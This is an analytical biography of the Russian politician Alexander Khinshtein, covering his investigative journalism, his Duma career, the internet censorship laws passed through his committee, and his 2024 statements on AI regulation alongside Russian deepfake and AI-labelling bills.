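# Alexander Khinshtein: journalist, State Duma committee chair and governor of Kursk region

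## From newspaper investigations to parliament, 1990s to 2019

Alexander Khinshtein, born in Moscow on 26 October 1974, is a Russian politician and former investigative journalist who governs Kursk region, on the border with Ukraine. He made his name at the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, entered the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, at the end of 2003, and chaired its committee on information policy and information technology from 22 January 2020 until December 2024. As chair, he spoke publicly about how Russia should regulate artificial intelligence. President Vladimir Putin made him acting governor of Kursk on 5 December 2024, when Ukrainian troops still held part of the region, and he was elected governor in September 2025. By most accounts, he had ties to law enforcement agencies before he held any office. Putin encouraged him to draw on his past work with them, according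 to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin appoints new governor for partially occupied Kursk region*.

### The Duma, the ruling party and the National Guard

The State Duma has 450 deputies, who vote on federal laws before these go to the upper house and the president. A candidate can win a seat either by getting the most votes in a single district, called a constituency, or through a party list. Parties receive list seats in proportion to their votes, and these seats go to the candidates high on their lists.

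In 2003, constituency contests and party lists each filled half the State Duma. In 2007 and 2011, every deputy came from a party list. *The Changing Demographics of the State Duma* (Kynev, 2022) dates the return of the half-and-half system to the 2016 election. Khinshtein's career spans all three periods, which is one reason short biographies of him get his seats wrong.

United Russia, the ruling party, has backed Putin throughout Khinshtein's time in politics. Putin created Rosgvardiya, the National Guard, by decree in April 2016 to fight terrorism and organised crime, and put Viktor Zolotov, the former head of his personal security service, in charge. It took in Interior Ministry troops, riot police and SWAT teams, with a planned strength of 350,000 to 400,000, according to Meduza's *Former Duma member becomes Rosgvardiya’s ideology adviser* (2016).

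### How the articles worked

Khinshtein left school in 1991 and spent the 1990s at Moskovsky Komsomolets, a popular Moscow daily usually called MK. He was already working as a reporter when he began studying journalism at Moscow State University, which he attended from 1996 to 2001. In 2007 he received a law degree from the Interior Ministry's university in Moscow.

His best-known stories concerned the money and property of senior officials. In 2008, on the front page of MK, Khinshtein accused Alexander Bastrykin of illegally running a property business in the Czech Republic. Bastrykin headed the Investigative Committee, a semi-autonomous body created the year before to handle criminal investigations. The Moscow Times' *Deputy Accuses Top Investigator of Illegal Business* describes the article in some detail.

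Khinshtein's article in MK included a scanned entry from a trade register kept by a Prague court. It listed Bastrykin and Olga Alexandrova, both with the same St Petersburg address, as co-owners of a company called LAW Bohemia. Khinshtein identified Alexandrova as Bastrykin's wife. The couple had founded the firm in 2000 with capital of 100,000 Czech crowns, about $6,600, which Khinshtein conceded was legal because Bastrykin held no public office at the time. But he argued that once Bastrykin became head of the Justice Ministry's branch in north-west Russia in July 2001, the law on government service obliged him to give up his post as the firm's director. Khinshtein ended by asking that the article count as "an official parliamentary inquiry" to the president, the prosecutor general and the head of the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic intelligence agency.

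This is competent reporting based on documents, but it has a weakness. The register entry, as The Moscow Times describes it, establishes who owned the company, but the alleged offence depends on who was running it, which a list of owners is not enough to show.

Two independent Russian outlets give only a general indication of where the document came from. Meduza's *‘It’s half-reward, half-trial’* (2024) describes Khinshtein as notorious at MK for collaborating closely with law enforcement, and IStories' *If You Can Handle It — You Can Handle It* attributes his fame to investigations based on "leaks" from the same agencies. Both are profiles that look back over decades, published by outlets that plainly dislike him, and neither ties the claim to a particular article or official. When The Moscow Times reached Khinshtein by phone about the Bastrykin story, he said, "You can either keep quiet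 or report on Bastrykin. I chose to report." His answer defends the decision to publish but doesn't explain how he got the document.

The circumstances fit the claim about leaks. Bastrykin was then in an open feud with the prosecutor general, Yury Chaika, which many observers connected with a struggle between rival clans around Putin. Khinshtein had taken a side, telling a tabloid a month earlier that the Investigative Committee was "an agency responsible to no one". Several people with access to files would have benefited from a damaging one on Bastrykin. But the Czech register is open to anyone, and Khinshtein, who already disliked the committee, could have ordered the extract himself. Readers of a printed article can check whether a document is real and supports the charge, and can see whom the author targeted, but they cannot learn from it who gave him the document or suggested looking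 in Prague. A pattern of targets across many articles might make one explanation likelier, though a pro-Kremlin reporter with no police sources could produce much the same pattern.

### The Kasyanov case

Three years earlier Khinshtein had made a more consequential accusation, against Mikhail Kasyanov. Kasyanov was Putin's prime minister from 2000 until February 2004, when Putin dismissed him shortly before a presidential election. A year later he reappeared as a critic of the president and hinted that he might run in 2008.

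In July 2005 Khinshtein wrote in MK that Kasyanov had used a sham transaction to acquire a state dacha, or country residence, at a fraction of its value. The estate, Sosnovka-1, lies by the river in western Moscow and was once home to Mikhail Suslov, the Communist Party's chief ideologue in the late Soviet period. RFE/RL's *Russia* (2005), from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes an 11-hectare park with a tennis court and a private beach, and values the estate at about $30 million. According to Klomegah (2005), in *POLITICS*, a report for the news agency IPS, Khinshtein said Kasyanov had bought the villa through front firms before leaving office. Klomegah also mentions a second property, on five hectares, which another newspaper valued at $40 million. Kasyanov replied that he had bought both legally.

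State dachas had been contentious long before this. A 2005 column in The Moscow Times traced the practice to 1990 and 1991, when Soviet ministers and their deputies, sensing defeat, privatised government dachas in huge numbers as a kind of retirement package. Russian readers therefore needed little explanation of this type of accusation, which could have applied to many other officials.

The story reached television within days. On 10 July state-owned Channel One broadcast a seven-minute report in which Khinshtein explained the alleged scheme from a boat moored opposite the dacha. The same day, news broke that prosecutors had opened a criminal case. On 11 July a spokeswoman for the Prosecutor General's Office told RFE/RL that it had "no official information" about any such case, but Khinshtein confirmed that it existed and said he was very happy about it.

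Reuters' *RUSSIA* (2005) identifies Khinshtein as a 30-year-old United Russia deputy on the Duma's anti-corruption committee and credits him with initiating the fraud investigation of a former prime minister. *Russia opens fraud investigation against former PM* (2005), from the legal news service JURIST, also reports that the investigation followed a deputy's allegations. Deputies have immunity from arrest and search unless their chamber lifts it. They can also send formal requests to state bodies, and Russian law requires the official who receives one to answer in writing, normally within 30 days. As both a journalist and a deputy, Khinshtein could publish an accusation, demand an official response, and then report on that response.

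Prosecutors cited the published material as grounds for the case, but they opened it on 1 July, and RFE/RL dates the first public accusations to the following week. If both dates are right, prosecutors opened the case before the article appeared. A deputy's request sent before publication could explain this, as could informal contact between Khinshtein and the investigators.

Kasyanov was not the formal target at first either. The case named Ramil Gaisin, director of the state enterprise VPK-Invest, on suspicion of causing large-scale property damage by deception or abuse of trust. The estate's history explains why. In 1996 the company Evikhon leased it from the state for 49 years. VPK-Invest later took over its management and in 2003 received the right to sell it. The company Amelia bought the estate that year and passed it on to Kasyanov in 2004.

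If Amelia was an independent buyer, Kasyanov acquired the property on the market from a private owner, and any fault in the original sale lay with VPK-Invest. If it was a front for Kasyanov, as Khinshtein maintained, a serving prime minister had in effect bought a public asset from his own government. The Irish Times' *Ex-PM turned Putin critic is stripped of luxury villa* reports that the estate fetched €300,000 at auction in 2003, when it was worth €24 million. This is strong evidence that the state sold far too cheaply, but weaker evidence about who arranged the sale. RFE/RL, Reuters and JURIST all relayed Khinshtein's accusation in 2005 without describing any document that connected Kasyanov to Amelia.

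In 2006 the Moscow Arbitration Court, which hears commercial disputes, recognised Kasyanov as a good-faith purchaser and refused to return the dacha to the state. The federal property agency filed new claims, and in 2007 a Moscow court ordered Kasyanov to give up the estate and pay about 108 million roubles, or some €3 million. The Irish Times breaks this down into €1.3 million for damage to the site and just under €2 million for unlawful enrichment. RFE/RL noted that another court had found the acquisition illegal a month earlier. Kasyanov called the ruling unfounded and political, and told reporters that the speed of the case indicated direction "from the top".

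The 2007 order concerned property. Klomegah wrote in August 2005 that the state had "charged" Kasyanov, but VOA's *Russian Court Orders Former PM to Return Luxury Home to State*, published after the order, states that the authorities had investigated the purchase without indicting him. Khinshtein had predicted in 2005 that an impartial prosecutor would take the matter to court and that Kasyanov would be punished. He was half right, since Kasyanov lost the house but no criminal court ever tested the claim that he had abused his office to get it.

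Many observers thought the case was politically motivated. Yevgeny Volk, head of the Moscow office of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, told RFE/RL that the article and the quick official reaction were "an obvious political action" to scare Kasyanov out of the presidential race. A Russia specialist at the US embassy told Klomegah that the authorities could have pursued abuse of office while Kasyanov was still prime minister. Khinshtein rejected this reading and called Kasyanov "the most corrupt prime minister in Russia's recent history".

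The two views are compatible. An official could have obtained a villa improperly, and the state could have pursued the matter only once he became an opponent. The embassy specialist's argument concerns the timing of the prosecution and doesn't settle the facts of the sale. The 2007 judgment is weak evidence for the original charge, because an earlier court had found for Kasyanov and critics accused the courts behind the later ruling of serving the Kremlin. In the Bastrykin case, by comparison, Khinshtein published his document and asked the president himself to act, but Bastrykin kept his job.

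Khinshtein also wrote political books during the 2000s, including *Yeltsin. Kremlin. Case History*, a hostile account of Boris Yeltsin's presidency, and a book on Boris Berezovsky and Roman Abramovich, two businessmen who rose in the Yeltsin years. Kasyanov also rose in those years, as Yeltsin's finance minister.

### Seats, and two years without one

Khinshtein first won a State Duma seat on 7 December 2003, in the rural Semyonov constituency in Nizhny Novgorod region. He took 85,032 votes, 38.8 per cent, about twice the total of the sitting deputy, Nikolay Kosterin. The official results list him as an independent, although The Moscow Times later wrote that he had won on the United Russia ticket. He joined the party around the time of that election.

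After Russia abolished constituencies for the 2007 election, Khinshtein was elected from the party list that year and again in 2011. During the latter term, he was deputy chairman of the Duma's committee on security and anti-corruption.

| Election or period | Route to the seat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | Semyonov constituency, as an independent | 38.8% |
| December 2007 and December 2011 | United Russia list | No constituency vote |
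| Autumn 2016 to September 2018 | None | Out of the Duma |
| September 2018 | Samara constituency, by-election | 57.0% |
| September 2021 | Samara constituency | 51.1% |

Some accounts omit the period in the third row, when Khinshtein was out of the Duma. Meduza's 2024 profile describes him as a deputy "since 2003", and IStories writes of several consecutive terms. The election results rule this out. Nadezhda Kolesnikova won the Samara seat in September 2016 and held it until she resigned in June 2018. In October 2016, Meduza itself called Khinshtein a former deputy who had served from 2003 to 2016. In May 2016 he had declined to enter the primaries, United Russia's internal contest for nominations. Soon afterwards he became an adviser to Sergei Neverov, who ran the party's General Council.

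On 24 October 2016 Khinshtein moved to Rosgvardiya as an adviser to Zolotov, who reportedly lobbied for his appointment to Kursk eight years later. His brief covered regulatory, ideological, propaganda and information work. Khinshtein confirmed that he had accepted the job but declined to say more. IStories writes that he was there to create a "positive image" for the agency, and notes that the appointment came soon after the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had reported that Zolotov owned property worth nearly 700 million roubles. Khinshtein had built his own reputation on stories of that kind. Navalny's report may not have been the reason for hiring him, since an agency six months old, with several hundred thousand staff, had ordinary reasons to want someone who knew both the press and the police.

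Kolesnikova's resignation allowed Khinshtein to return to parliament, because her constituency seat had to be filled through a by-election. He won it for United Russia on 9 September 2018 with 117,726 votes, against 29,868 for the Communist runner-up, Mikhail Abdalkin, and left his Rosgvardiya post the same day. His constituency until he went to Kursk was Samara, a city on the Volga where he later filed complaints against local officials. In November 2019 United Russia made him a deputy secretary of its General Council, whose head he had advised three years before.

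## Chairing the Duma's information committee, 2020 to 2024

Two months after that promotion, Khinshtein replaced Leonid Levin as chair of the State Duma's Committee on Information Policy, Information Technologies and Communications. Sergey Boyarsky, one of his deputies, succeeded him when he left for Kursk. During Khinshtein's nearly five years as chair, the Duma passed a long series of laws restricting what Russians may publish and read, and press accounts credit him with many of them. IStories, for example, calls him the author of bills on social networks, foreign IT companies, "fake news", VPNs and "LGBT propaganda". The evidence is stronger for some of these attributions than for others.

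### What a committee chair controls

A bill must pass three readings in the State Duma. According to The Moscow Times' *How Bill Becomes Law in Russia*, deputies debate its basic provisions at the first reading and then send it to a committee, which works amendments into a new draft. They go through that draft article by article at the second reading and hold a single vote on the whole text at the third, where it needs at least 226 votes to pass. A committee chair has most influence between the first and second readings, when the committee recommends which amendments to accept. The bill that returns to the chamber can contain provisions that were not in the original.

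Chairs also became more prominent during Khinshtein's career. In *Статус председателей парламентских комитетов в Государственной Думе VI-VIII созывов*, a study of committee chairs, Zaripov (2025) analysed who co-signed 5,810 bills over the three Duma terms since 2011. In the first term, chairs mainly helped to develop bills in their own fields. In the next two, most signed more often and on unrelated subjects, while changes to the Duma's rules expanded their powers. Zaripov notes that each chair had a personal strategy, so the averages are a poor guide to Khinshtein himself. But they make a chair's signature weaker evidence of authorship, since a bill's drafters might simply have wanted a well-placed co-sponsor.

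Press accounts often conflate Khinshtein's three roles in legislation. He was the author of some bills, meaning that he signed them when they were introduced in the Duma. As chair, he steered bills through committee, including ones that other deputies had written. He also frequently announced and explained measures on his Telegram channel, whether or not he had helped draft them.

### Three internet laws in one day

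On 23 December 2020 the State Duma passed three laws on online content, and Putin signed them a week later. Khinshtein co-authored the one that lets the state block websites for "censoring" Russian media. Interfax's *State Duma adopts Internet censorship law* (2020) names him and three of his deputies on the committee, including Boyarsky, as its authors. They submitted the bill on 19 November, and their committee endorsed it on 7 December.

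Under this law the Prosecutor General's Office, with the Foreign Ministry's consent, can designate the owner of a website as a violator of Russians' rights. Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for media and the internet, then enters the site in a register and sends a warning. If the owner doesn't lift the restrictions on Russian material, Roskomnadzor can block all or part of the site. *Regulation of social media in Russia* (Richter, 2021) points out that the law does not define the restrictions that can lead to these measures. In practice Roskomnadzor had objected when platforms labelled an outlet as state media or dropped an account from a list of popular ones.

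The bill's sponsors argued that Russians were losing access to information. In their explanatory note, they counted at least 20 cases since April 2020 in which Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and others had restricted content from state outlets such as RT. Human Rights Watch's *New Law Would Expand Internet Censorship in Russia* (2020) concedes that the platforms' moderation is often opaque and inconsistent, but argues that blocking services used by millions of Russians would reduce access to information. This objection is hard to answer, because blocking a site for hiding an RT video would also cut Russians off from everything else on it. Khinshtein seems to have seen the difficulty, since he said he expected the authorities to use the law "very cautiously and very carefully" and hoped it would not lead to the blocking of YouTube.

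Khinshtein cannot have introduced the bill that became the law on social networks. OVD-Info's *Legislative restrictions of freedom of assembly at the end of 2020* (2020), from a Russian group that monitors political persecution, traces the law to a bill that Boyarsky and Andrei Alshevskikh introduced in July 2017. Other deputies and senators joined them later, and the bill passed its first reading in April 2018. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Bill No. 223849-7 including content moderation regulation* dates the bill's introduction to December 2017 instead. On either date, Khinshtein was working for Rosgvardiya and had no seat in the Duma.

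The bill then stalled for more than two and a half years. On 21 December 2020 the committee responsible for it, which Khinshtein now chaired, recommended an amendment from Boyarsky that required networks to find and block calls to join unauthorised protests. The second reading took place on 22 December and the third on 23 December. Khinshtein's documented role was to move the stalled bill forward as committee chair, which may have mattered more than writing it.

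The law took effect on 1 February 2021 and covers social networks with at least 500,000 daily users in Russia. Global Voices' *New Russian law demands self-censorship from social media platforms* (2021) explains that internet providers and hosting companies had previously blocked content when officials or courts told them to. Now the networks must look for illegal content themselves. What they must remove includes child pornography and instructions for suicide or making drugs, which many countries ban, but also indecent expressions of disrespect for the state, calls to unauthorised rallies and "unreliable socially significant information" that could cause harm. If a network can't decide whether a post is illegal, it must refer the post to Roskomnadzor within 24 hours and restrict access while it waits. Users can appeal to the network and then to Roskomnadzor, which may order the network to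 restore the post.

ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, called for the repeal of all three December laws. It objected especially to making networks search for such a wide range of material, which it said went far beyond the limits on speech that international standards allow. Richter also cites the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who in 2021 named Russia as one of three countries whose new laws gave the authorities excessive discretion to make platforms delete content.

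According to Russian Search News, Khinshtein and Boyarsky wrote the third law to fine website owners and hosting providers that refuse to delete banned content. They argued that existing law ordered removal but set no punishment for ignoring the order. A company now faces a fine of 800,000 to 4 million roubles (about $11,000 to $54,000) for a first offence and up to 20 per cent of its annual revenue for a repeat offence.

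Meduza's *Tech giants beware* (2020) reports that the bill Khinshtein co-wrote originally had only flat fines, of up to 15 million roubles. It reports that in December the Duma's committee on state-building and legislation, which he did not chair, approved a much tougher version that linked fines to revenue. Meduza calculated that Google's Russian subsidiary could owe nearly 15 billion roubles under the new formula. The early fines were far smaller. By June 2021, Richter reports, Facebook and Instagram had accumulated 43 million roubles in fines for failing to block banned material, Twitter 27.9 million, and Google and YouTube 6 million.

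### Offices for foreign companies

Facebook and Twitter had no offices in Russia, so it was unclear who would pay such fines. The next major law addressed this. In a Telegram post of 21 May, Khinshtein announced a bill that would make foreign IT companies with a daily audience of more than 500,000 in Russia open offices there (The Moscow Times, 2021). The day before, he had explained that separate legal entities would each need their own office even if one company owned both (TASS, *Facebook, Instagram will may have to open separate branches in Russia*).

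Putin signed the law on 1 July 2021. It requires these companies to set up a branch, representative office or Russian subsidiary, open an online account with Roskomnadzor, and follow Russian law. Those that refuse risk a ban on advertising, removal from search results, restrictions on payments and, at worst, a complete block. The official aim was equal conditions for Russian and foreign businesses. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the State Duma, said more bluntly that foreign companies had been given the chance to regulate themselves and had failed, so the state needed means of compulsion, "first of all economic ones". Supporters could call this sovereignty, meaning that a company earning money from Russians should answer to Russian courts.

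The courts had little part in enforcing the law, however. Russian legal experts cited by Richter objected that Roskomnadzor could impose sanctions at its own discretion, without a court judgment, and in areas such as advertising and payments that belonged to other agencies. Reports from May 2021 show Khinshtein announcing and interpreting the bill, while IStories credits him with writing it, and he could well have done both.

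### The army "fakes" law and foreign agents

On 4 March 2022, eight days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the State Duma passed a law against "fake" news about the army. The law added Article 207.3 to the Criminal Code, which punishes knowingly spreading false information about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. Interfax's *State Duma to counter fake news on social networks* (2022) reports that Vasily Piskaryov, chair of the security and anti-corruption committee, presented the amendments. Their sponsors attached them to a bill already awaiting its second reading, so the Duma could create a serious new crime within days.

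Khinshtein, who supported the invasion, promoted the law and said that it "concerns all citizens, not only Russian ones". The "fake news" bill that IStories attributes to him is a separate measure that set fines for false reports about government agencies. Human Rights Watch later reported that Russia had tightened "draconian" laws on expression and association since autumn 2020, leaving almost no room for public dissent.

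Khinshtein was also the public face of foreign-agent laws that other people drafted. "Foreign agent" is a status that the Justice Ministry gives to organisations and individuals, who must then put a prominent label on what they publish. Until 2022 the ministry had to prove that they had received foreign money. A bill submitted on 25 April that year replaced this requirement with a much looser test of foreign support or influence. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Proposed law to allow Russia declare new ‘foreign agents’* (2022) reports that the new definition covered organisational or scientific help and even "persuasion". It is difficult to see how anyone could disprove foreign persuasion, which, unlike a payment, leaves no bank record.

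Members of the Duma's commission on foreign interference wrote that bill. Meduza's *Russia's next 'foreign agents' law* (2022) reports that co-author Andrey Lugovoi, first deputy chair of the security committee, said Russia needed it because unfriendly countries wanted to influence its citizens and policies. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Proposed Russian legislation expands 'foreign agent' regulations* (2022) urged deputies to reject it and let the press work freely.

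The rules on foreign agents kept tightening until Khinshtein left. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia looking to strip ‘foreign agents’ of income* (2024) reports that in December 2024 Volodin announced that foreign agents' income from property, bank deposits and dividends would go into special rouble accounts, which they could not withdraw from until they lost the status. In *PR man appointed Kursk governor*, a profile for the business outlet The Bell, Mironenko calls Khinshtein the main spokesman for the laws toughening this system, which fits the evidence better than "author".

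### "LGBT propaganda"

Khinshtein helped develop, as well as publicize, the 2022 ban on "LGBT propaganda" among adults. Russia already prohibited such material for minors. According to TASS, he announced on 11 July 2022 that his committee proposed extending the ban to audiences of any age, in the media, in films, on the internet and offline. He wrote that he fully supported Volodin's position on the subject and that the committee had already started work. The Insider's *The State Duma Committee called for banning "propaganda of non-traditional relations"* reported that the proposal would also forbid showing children any information that "demonstrates" non-traditional sexual relations, and that breaking the ban would be an administrative offence. Russian law punishes such offences mostly with fines.

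On 18 July a group of deputies from other parties submitted their own bill on the issue. Sources who spoke to Meduza (2022) presumed that Volodin was behind it, but doubted it would pass because no United Russia deputy had signed it. MEMRI's *As Russia Prepares To Pass Laws Restricting LGBT 'Propaganda'* (2022) describes Khinshtein's committee as preparing a more comprehensive bill so as not to be outdone.

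The bill's prospects were still in dispute in September, when the news outlet Baza claimed that the government had decided not to back it. Khinshtein then published images of what he said was the official reply, which ended with a statement of government support. Meduza's *Russian lawmaker disputes report that government rejected bill expanding 'LGBT propaganda' law* (2022) calls it his bill, and Meduza's *In surprise shake-up, Putin appoints ‘PR specialist’ Alexander Khinshtein* (2024) calls him a co-author. He can be called the bill's author and spokesman as well as the committee's chair, though he didn't invent the idea alone and Volodin's backing surely helped.

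The State Duma passed the law on 24 November 2022. Khinshtein defended it by calling LGBT "an element of hybrid warfare" and said that Russia had to protect its values, its society and its children. The appeal to children justifies less than he suggested, because a ban covering minors was already in force and the 2022 law mainly added restrictions on what adults could say to other adults. The political scientist Bovt, whose commentary MEMRI translated that July, had warned of a return to the worst Soviet practices.

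IStories reports that the authorities opened the first case under the law in January 2023, against the publishing house Popcorn Books, after Khinshtein filed a complaint.

### VPNs, bloggers and YouTube

A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's connection through a server elsewhere, which can give access to sites blocked in the user's country. IStories lists VPN regulation among Khinshtein's bills but doesn't identify a specific bill. The social-network law that his committee handled in 2020 includes a related rule requiring networks to remove technical instructions for reaching banned material.

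In July 2024 the Duma amended a telecommunications bill to require anyone in Russia with more than 10,000 subscribers on a social network to register with Roskomnadzor. Khinshtein explained on Telegram that those who failed to register could not accept donations or post advertisements. Another amendment required networks with over 500,000 daily users to give user data to Roskomnadzor and the Federal Security Service on request. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Social media platforms to hand over user data in Russian crackdown* (2024) reports that these changes were made at the second and third readings, the late stage at which a committee has most control over the text.

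Mironenko also writes that Khinshtein announced the slowdown of YouTube in 2024. Richter writes that Roskomnadzor had already slowed Twitter's traffic from 10 March to 15 May 2021, using new filtering equipment, because the company had not deleted banned posts. At first, Roskomnadzor also slowed many other websites by mistake, including those of government agencies. By the end, Twitter had removed all but 563 of about 5,900 tweets, and Roskomnadzor warned that YouTube and Facebook could be next.

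Khinshtein announced that YouTube would be slowed down, a measure that required no new bill or Duma vote. Because this fell outside his committee's legislative work, the announcement suggests that by 2024 he spoke for internet policy in general. His position had also shifted since 2020, when he hoped YouTube would stay open, although slowing the site is not the same as blocking it.

### Complaints in Samara

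In his constituency, Khinshtein pursued local officials much as he had pursued federal ones in print, but now often sent his accusations straight to law enforcement. In April 2023, according to IStories, he accused two Samara officials of "promoting same-sex love" and creating a "gay lobby". Denis Leontovich, who worked for the regional youth policy agency, emigrated after public harassment. Sergey Burtsev, the region's youth policy minister, resigned.

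In November he complained to the Interior Ministry and the Prosecutor General's Office about Vera Shcherbacheva, an employee of the Samara administration. He suspected her of concealing her children's American citizenship and brought up her reposts of Navalny's investigations. The authorities later searched her home as part of a fraud case, and she resigned and left the country. He published similar accusations against other Samara officials he considered anti-Russian or opposed to the war. That summer he had attacked the Grushinsky Festival for supposedly banning "patriotic songs". An official who knew him in Samara told IStories that "cautious and rational people" there kept their distance from him.

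In each of these cases, Khinshtein made an accusation and the target then lost a job or left Russia. The causal link is most convincing for Leontovich, who left after being harassed over the subject Khinshtein had raised. It is less clear for Shcherbacheva, because his complaint was about citizenship and political loyalty, while the search concerned fraud. Investigators may have looked for an offence after he drew attention to her, or they may already have known of one.

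The larger claim is that Khinshtein caused the removal of Dmitry Azarov, the governor of Samara region. 7x7's *State Duma deputy Alexander Khinshtein to lead Kursk Oblast* (2024) comes closest to making this claim. It describes him as known for filing reports against the region's officials, "including Governor Dmitry Azarov, who was eventually removed from office". That sentence doesn't say that the complaint led to the removal, and it gives neither the contents of the complaint nor any official response. The article also wrongly says that Khinshtein represented Samara for five terms. Meduza says he had managed to purge prominent regional officials before, but doesn't mention Azarov.

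The president, not a Duma deputy, has the power to dismiss a governor, and he may have had many reasons to replace Azarov. Khinshtein's complaints might have been among them. But the evidence that Khinshtein campaigned against people in Azarov's region is much stronger than the evidence that he ended Azarov's career. He also did not break completely with the governor's circle, since he later took one of Azarov's advisers, Svetlana Drozdova, with him to Kursk.

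### Sanctions

The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have all imposed sanctions on Khinshtein. Britain did so in 2022 in connection with the war against Ukraine. On 24 March that year, the U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned 328 members of the State Duma and dozens of defence companies as "key enablers of the invasion", and said its action was in line with those of the EU, Britain and Canada. The stated ground was support for the war, and the American sanctions applied to deputies as a group, regardless of their work on internet policy.

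## What he said about AI, and what Russian law did

Khinshtein made his fullest known statement on artificial intelligence in a short exchange with journalists on 11 April 2024, just before his committee met at a venue of the bank Promsvyazbank. Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) reports his remarks in English.

He mainly argued that AI needed its own law. Businesses had accepted declarations on the ethical development of AI, which he called "very good", but he wanted a law to regulate the field in general. He said that only two laws then mentioned AI, and only through "referencing norms", or clauses that refer to it in passing. He also said that regulation must not "arrest technical progress" and that AI "must be managed by human beings". Nobody had started drafting yet. He expected the subject to come up during work on the Digital Code, a planned single law for the digital sphere,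 which does not quite fit his call for a separate law. Perhaps he saw that work as a chance to decide what an AI law should contain.

Khinshtein had a point about how little AI law Russia had. *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте* (Paschenko, 2026), a legal analysis from Kuban State University, traces Russian AI regulation to a presidential decree of October 2019 and, in part, a law of April 2020 that set up an experiment in Moscow. The purpose of that law was to create special conditions for developing and using AI in the city, so if Khinshtein counted it as one of his two, he understated what it did. The declarations he praised probably included the ethics code that the AI Alliance, an industry group, published in October 2021.

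These remarks can show what position Khinshtein took in public as committee chair and how far along he thought the work was, but they are a poor guide to how he would have voted on a particular bill. Almost anyone in the debate could endorse a law that doesn't hinder progress and keeps people in charge. The disagreements start with what companies must do and what happens if they don't, which he didn't address. The English text also contains an error ("ethnical" for "ethical"), so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single word.

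### The internet and the PC

Khinshtein supported his case with two comparisons. In one, he asked, "Today we regulate the internet, so why should we not regulate AI". This works as a reply to people who think a new technology is beyond the reach of law. According to Paschenko, there was a long-standing view in Russia that AI was moving so fast that rules would only get in its way, or that it was too early for separate rules on AI. Russia regulated the internet even though the same objections could have been made then.

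But the comparison is much less useful for deciding what the rules should be. The internet laws that passed through his committee deal mainly with published material, which a network can be made to delete. A fake video on a social network fits this pattern well enough, but an AI system that screens loan applications doesn't, because there is no post to delete. Whether the system treats people fairly depends on how the developers trained and tested it and how the bank uses its results, so a legislator would have to think about testing, records and liability.

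The comparison also fits poorly with his promise not to hold back progress. He spoke of giving AI "a certain legal framework". The framework he had helped build for the internet allowed the state to block foreign services, so AI companies had some reason to wonder if he meant the same for them.

In his other comparison, about control, he said that people cannot perform as many operations per second as an ordinary PC, but "a PC depends on us, not we on it". He was right that speed alone doesn't put a machine in charge. But people don't necessarily control computers just because they build and power them. Hospitals and banks now depend on computers, and someone who can switch a system off may not notice in time that they should.

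A PC running ordinary software also follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and its developers can't always predict what it will do. This difference matters more for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. As Paschenko points out, agents spread widely only in 2025, so Khinshtein can hardly be blamed for leaving them out.

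The argument also implies that no law is needed, because machines that depend on people by their nature are already under human control. Yet he had just said that AI "cannot simply evolve by itself without human control". The most charitable reading is that the PC illustrates the relationship he wanted the law to preserve. He didn't propose any rule that would preserve it, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision or an obligation to keep a working means of shutting a system down.

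### Other people's deepfake bills

Khinshtein is not known for any comparable statement on deepfakes, which are images, video or voice recordings that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. He may well have mentioned them on Telegram, where he commented on many subjects, but other people made the main proposals and were the ones the press quoted.

In September 2024, while Khinshtein was still a committee chair, the Duma deputy Yaroslav Nilov and the senator Alexey Pushkov proposed making the use of deepfakes an aggravating circumstance in several articles of the Criminal Code. Pushkov headed an information policy commission in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. TASS's *Russia may adopt bill on punishment for deepfakes use* lists the proposed maximum penalties: a fine of 1.5 million roubles (about $16,400) or two years in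 prison for defamation, and a fine of 400,000 roubles or six years in prison for fraud.

The defamation clause covered the use of a victim's image or voice, "including" artificial ones, so it could have applied to someone who defamed a person with a genuine recording as well as with a deepfake. Pushkov called the bill unprecedented and hoped it would pass its first reading by the summer of 2025.

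Bill 718538-8 was still a proposal when Alikhadzhieva (2025) examined it in *Перспективы установления уголовной ответственности за совершение преступлений с использованием технологий подмены личности*. Later statements suggest that it had made little progress. In July 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that the government was still working on measures against deepfake fraud (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). In September the lawyer Boris Gerasin noted that Russian law had no direct ban on deepfakes, although the Civil Code restricted their use (RT, *Юрист Герасин рассказал, по каким признакам можно распознать дипфейк*, 2026). Neither remark is conclusive, because a law could set harsher sentences for fraud without banning deepfakes.

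The bill would have met little of what Khinshtein asked for in April 2024. Because it punished only criminal uses of AI, it wouldn't have hindered developers, but it was also far from a general law on AI.

### Labels and elections

In April 2025, as the Duma discussed an early draft of a general AI law, another deputy, Andrey Svintsov, proposed starting with compulsory labels on AI content (www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025)). That November the Duma had two bills on the subject, according to a summary by the law firm KKMP. Bill 1069302-8 would require a label on any video that AI had created or altered, and bill 1069331-8 would make it an administrative offence to leave the label off. On 14 November the committee responsible sent the first bill to the Duma's Council, which sets the agenda. That committee was probably Khinshtein's old one, by then under Sergey Boyarsky,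 because the bill amends the law on information.

A compulsory label would have gone beyond voluntary declarations, as Khinshtein wanted. But it would do less to stop the people who cause the most worry. A fraudster who imitates a grandson's voice won't add a warning, so the burden would fall mainly on people who didn't intend to deceive anyone. Supporters could answer that a missing label would be a simple offence to prove, because the authorities wouldn't have to show that the video harmed anyone.

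In July 2026, during the second reading of the general AI law, the Duma rejected a Communist amendment that would have made labels compulsory and let the government set the procedure. The vote doesn't rule out the November bills, which are narrower because they cover only video, but it probably made them less likely to pass.

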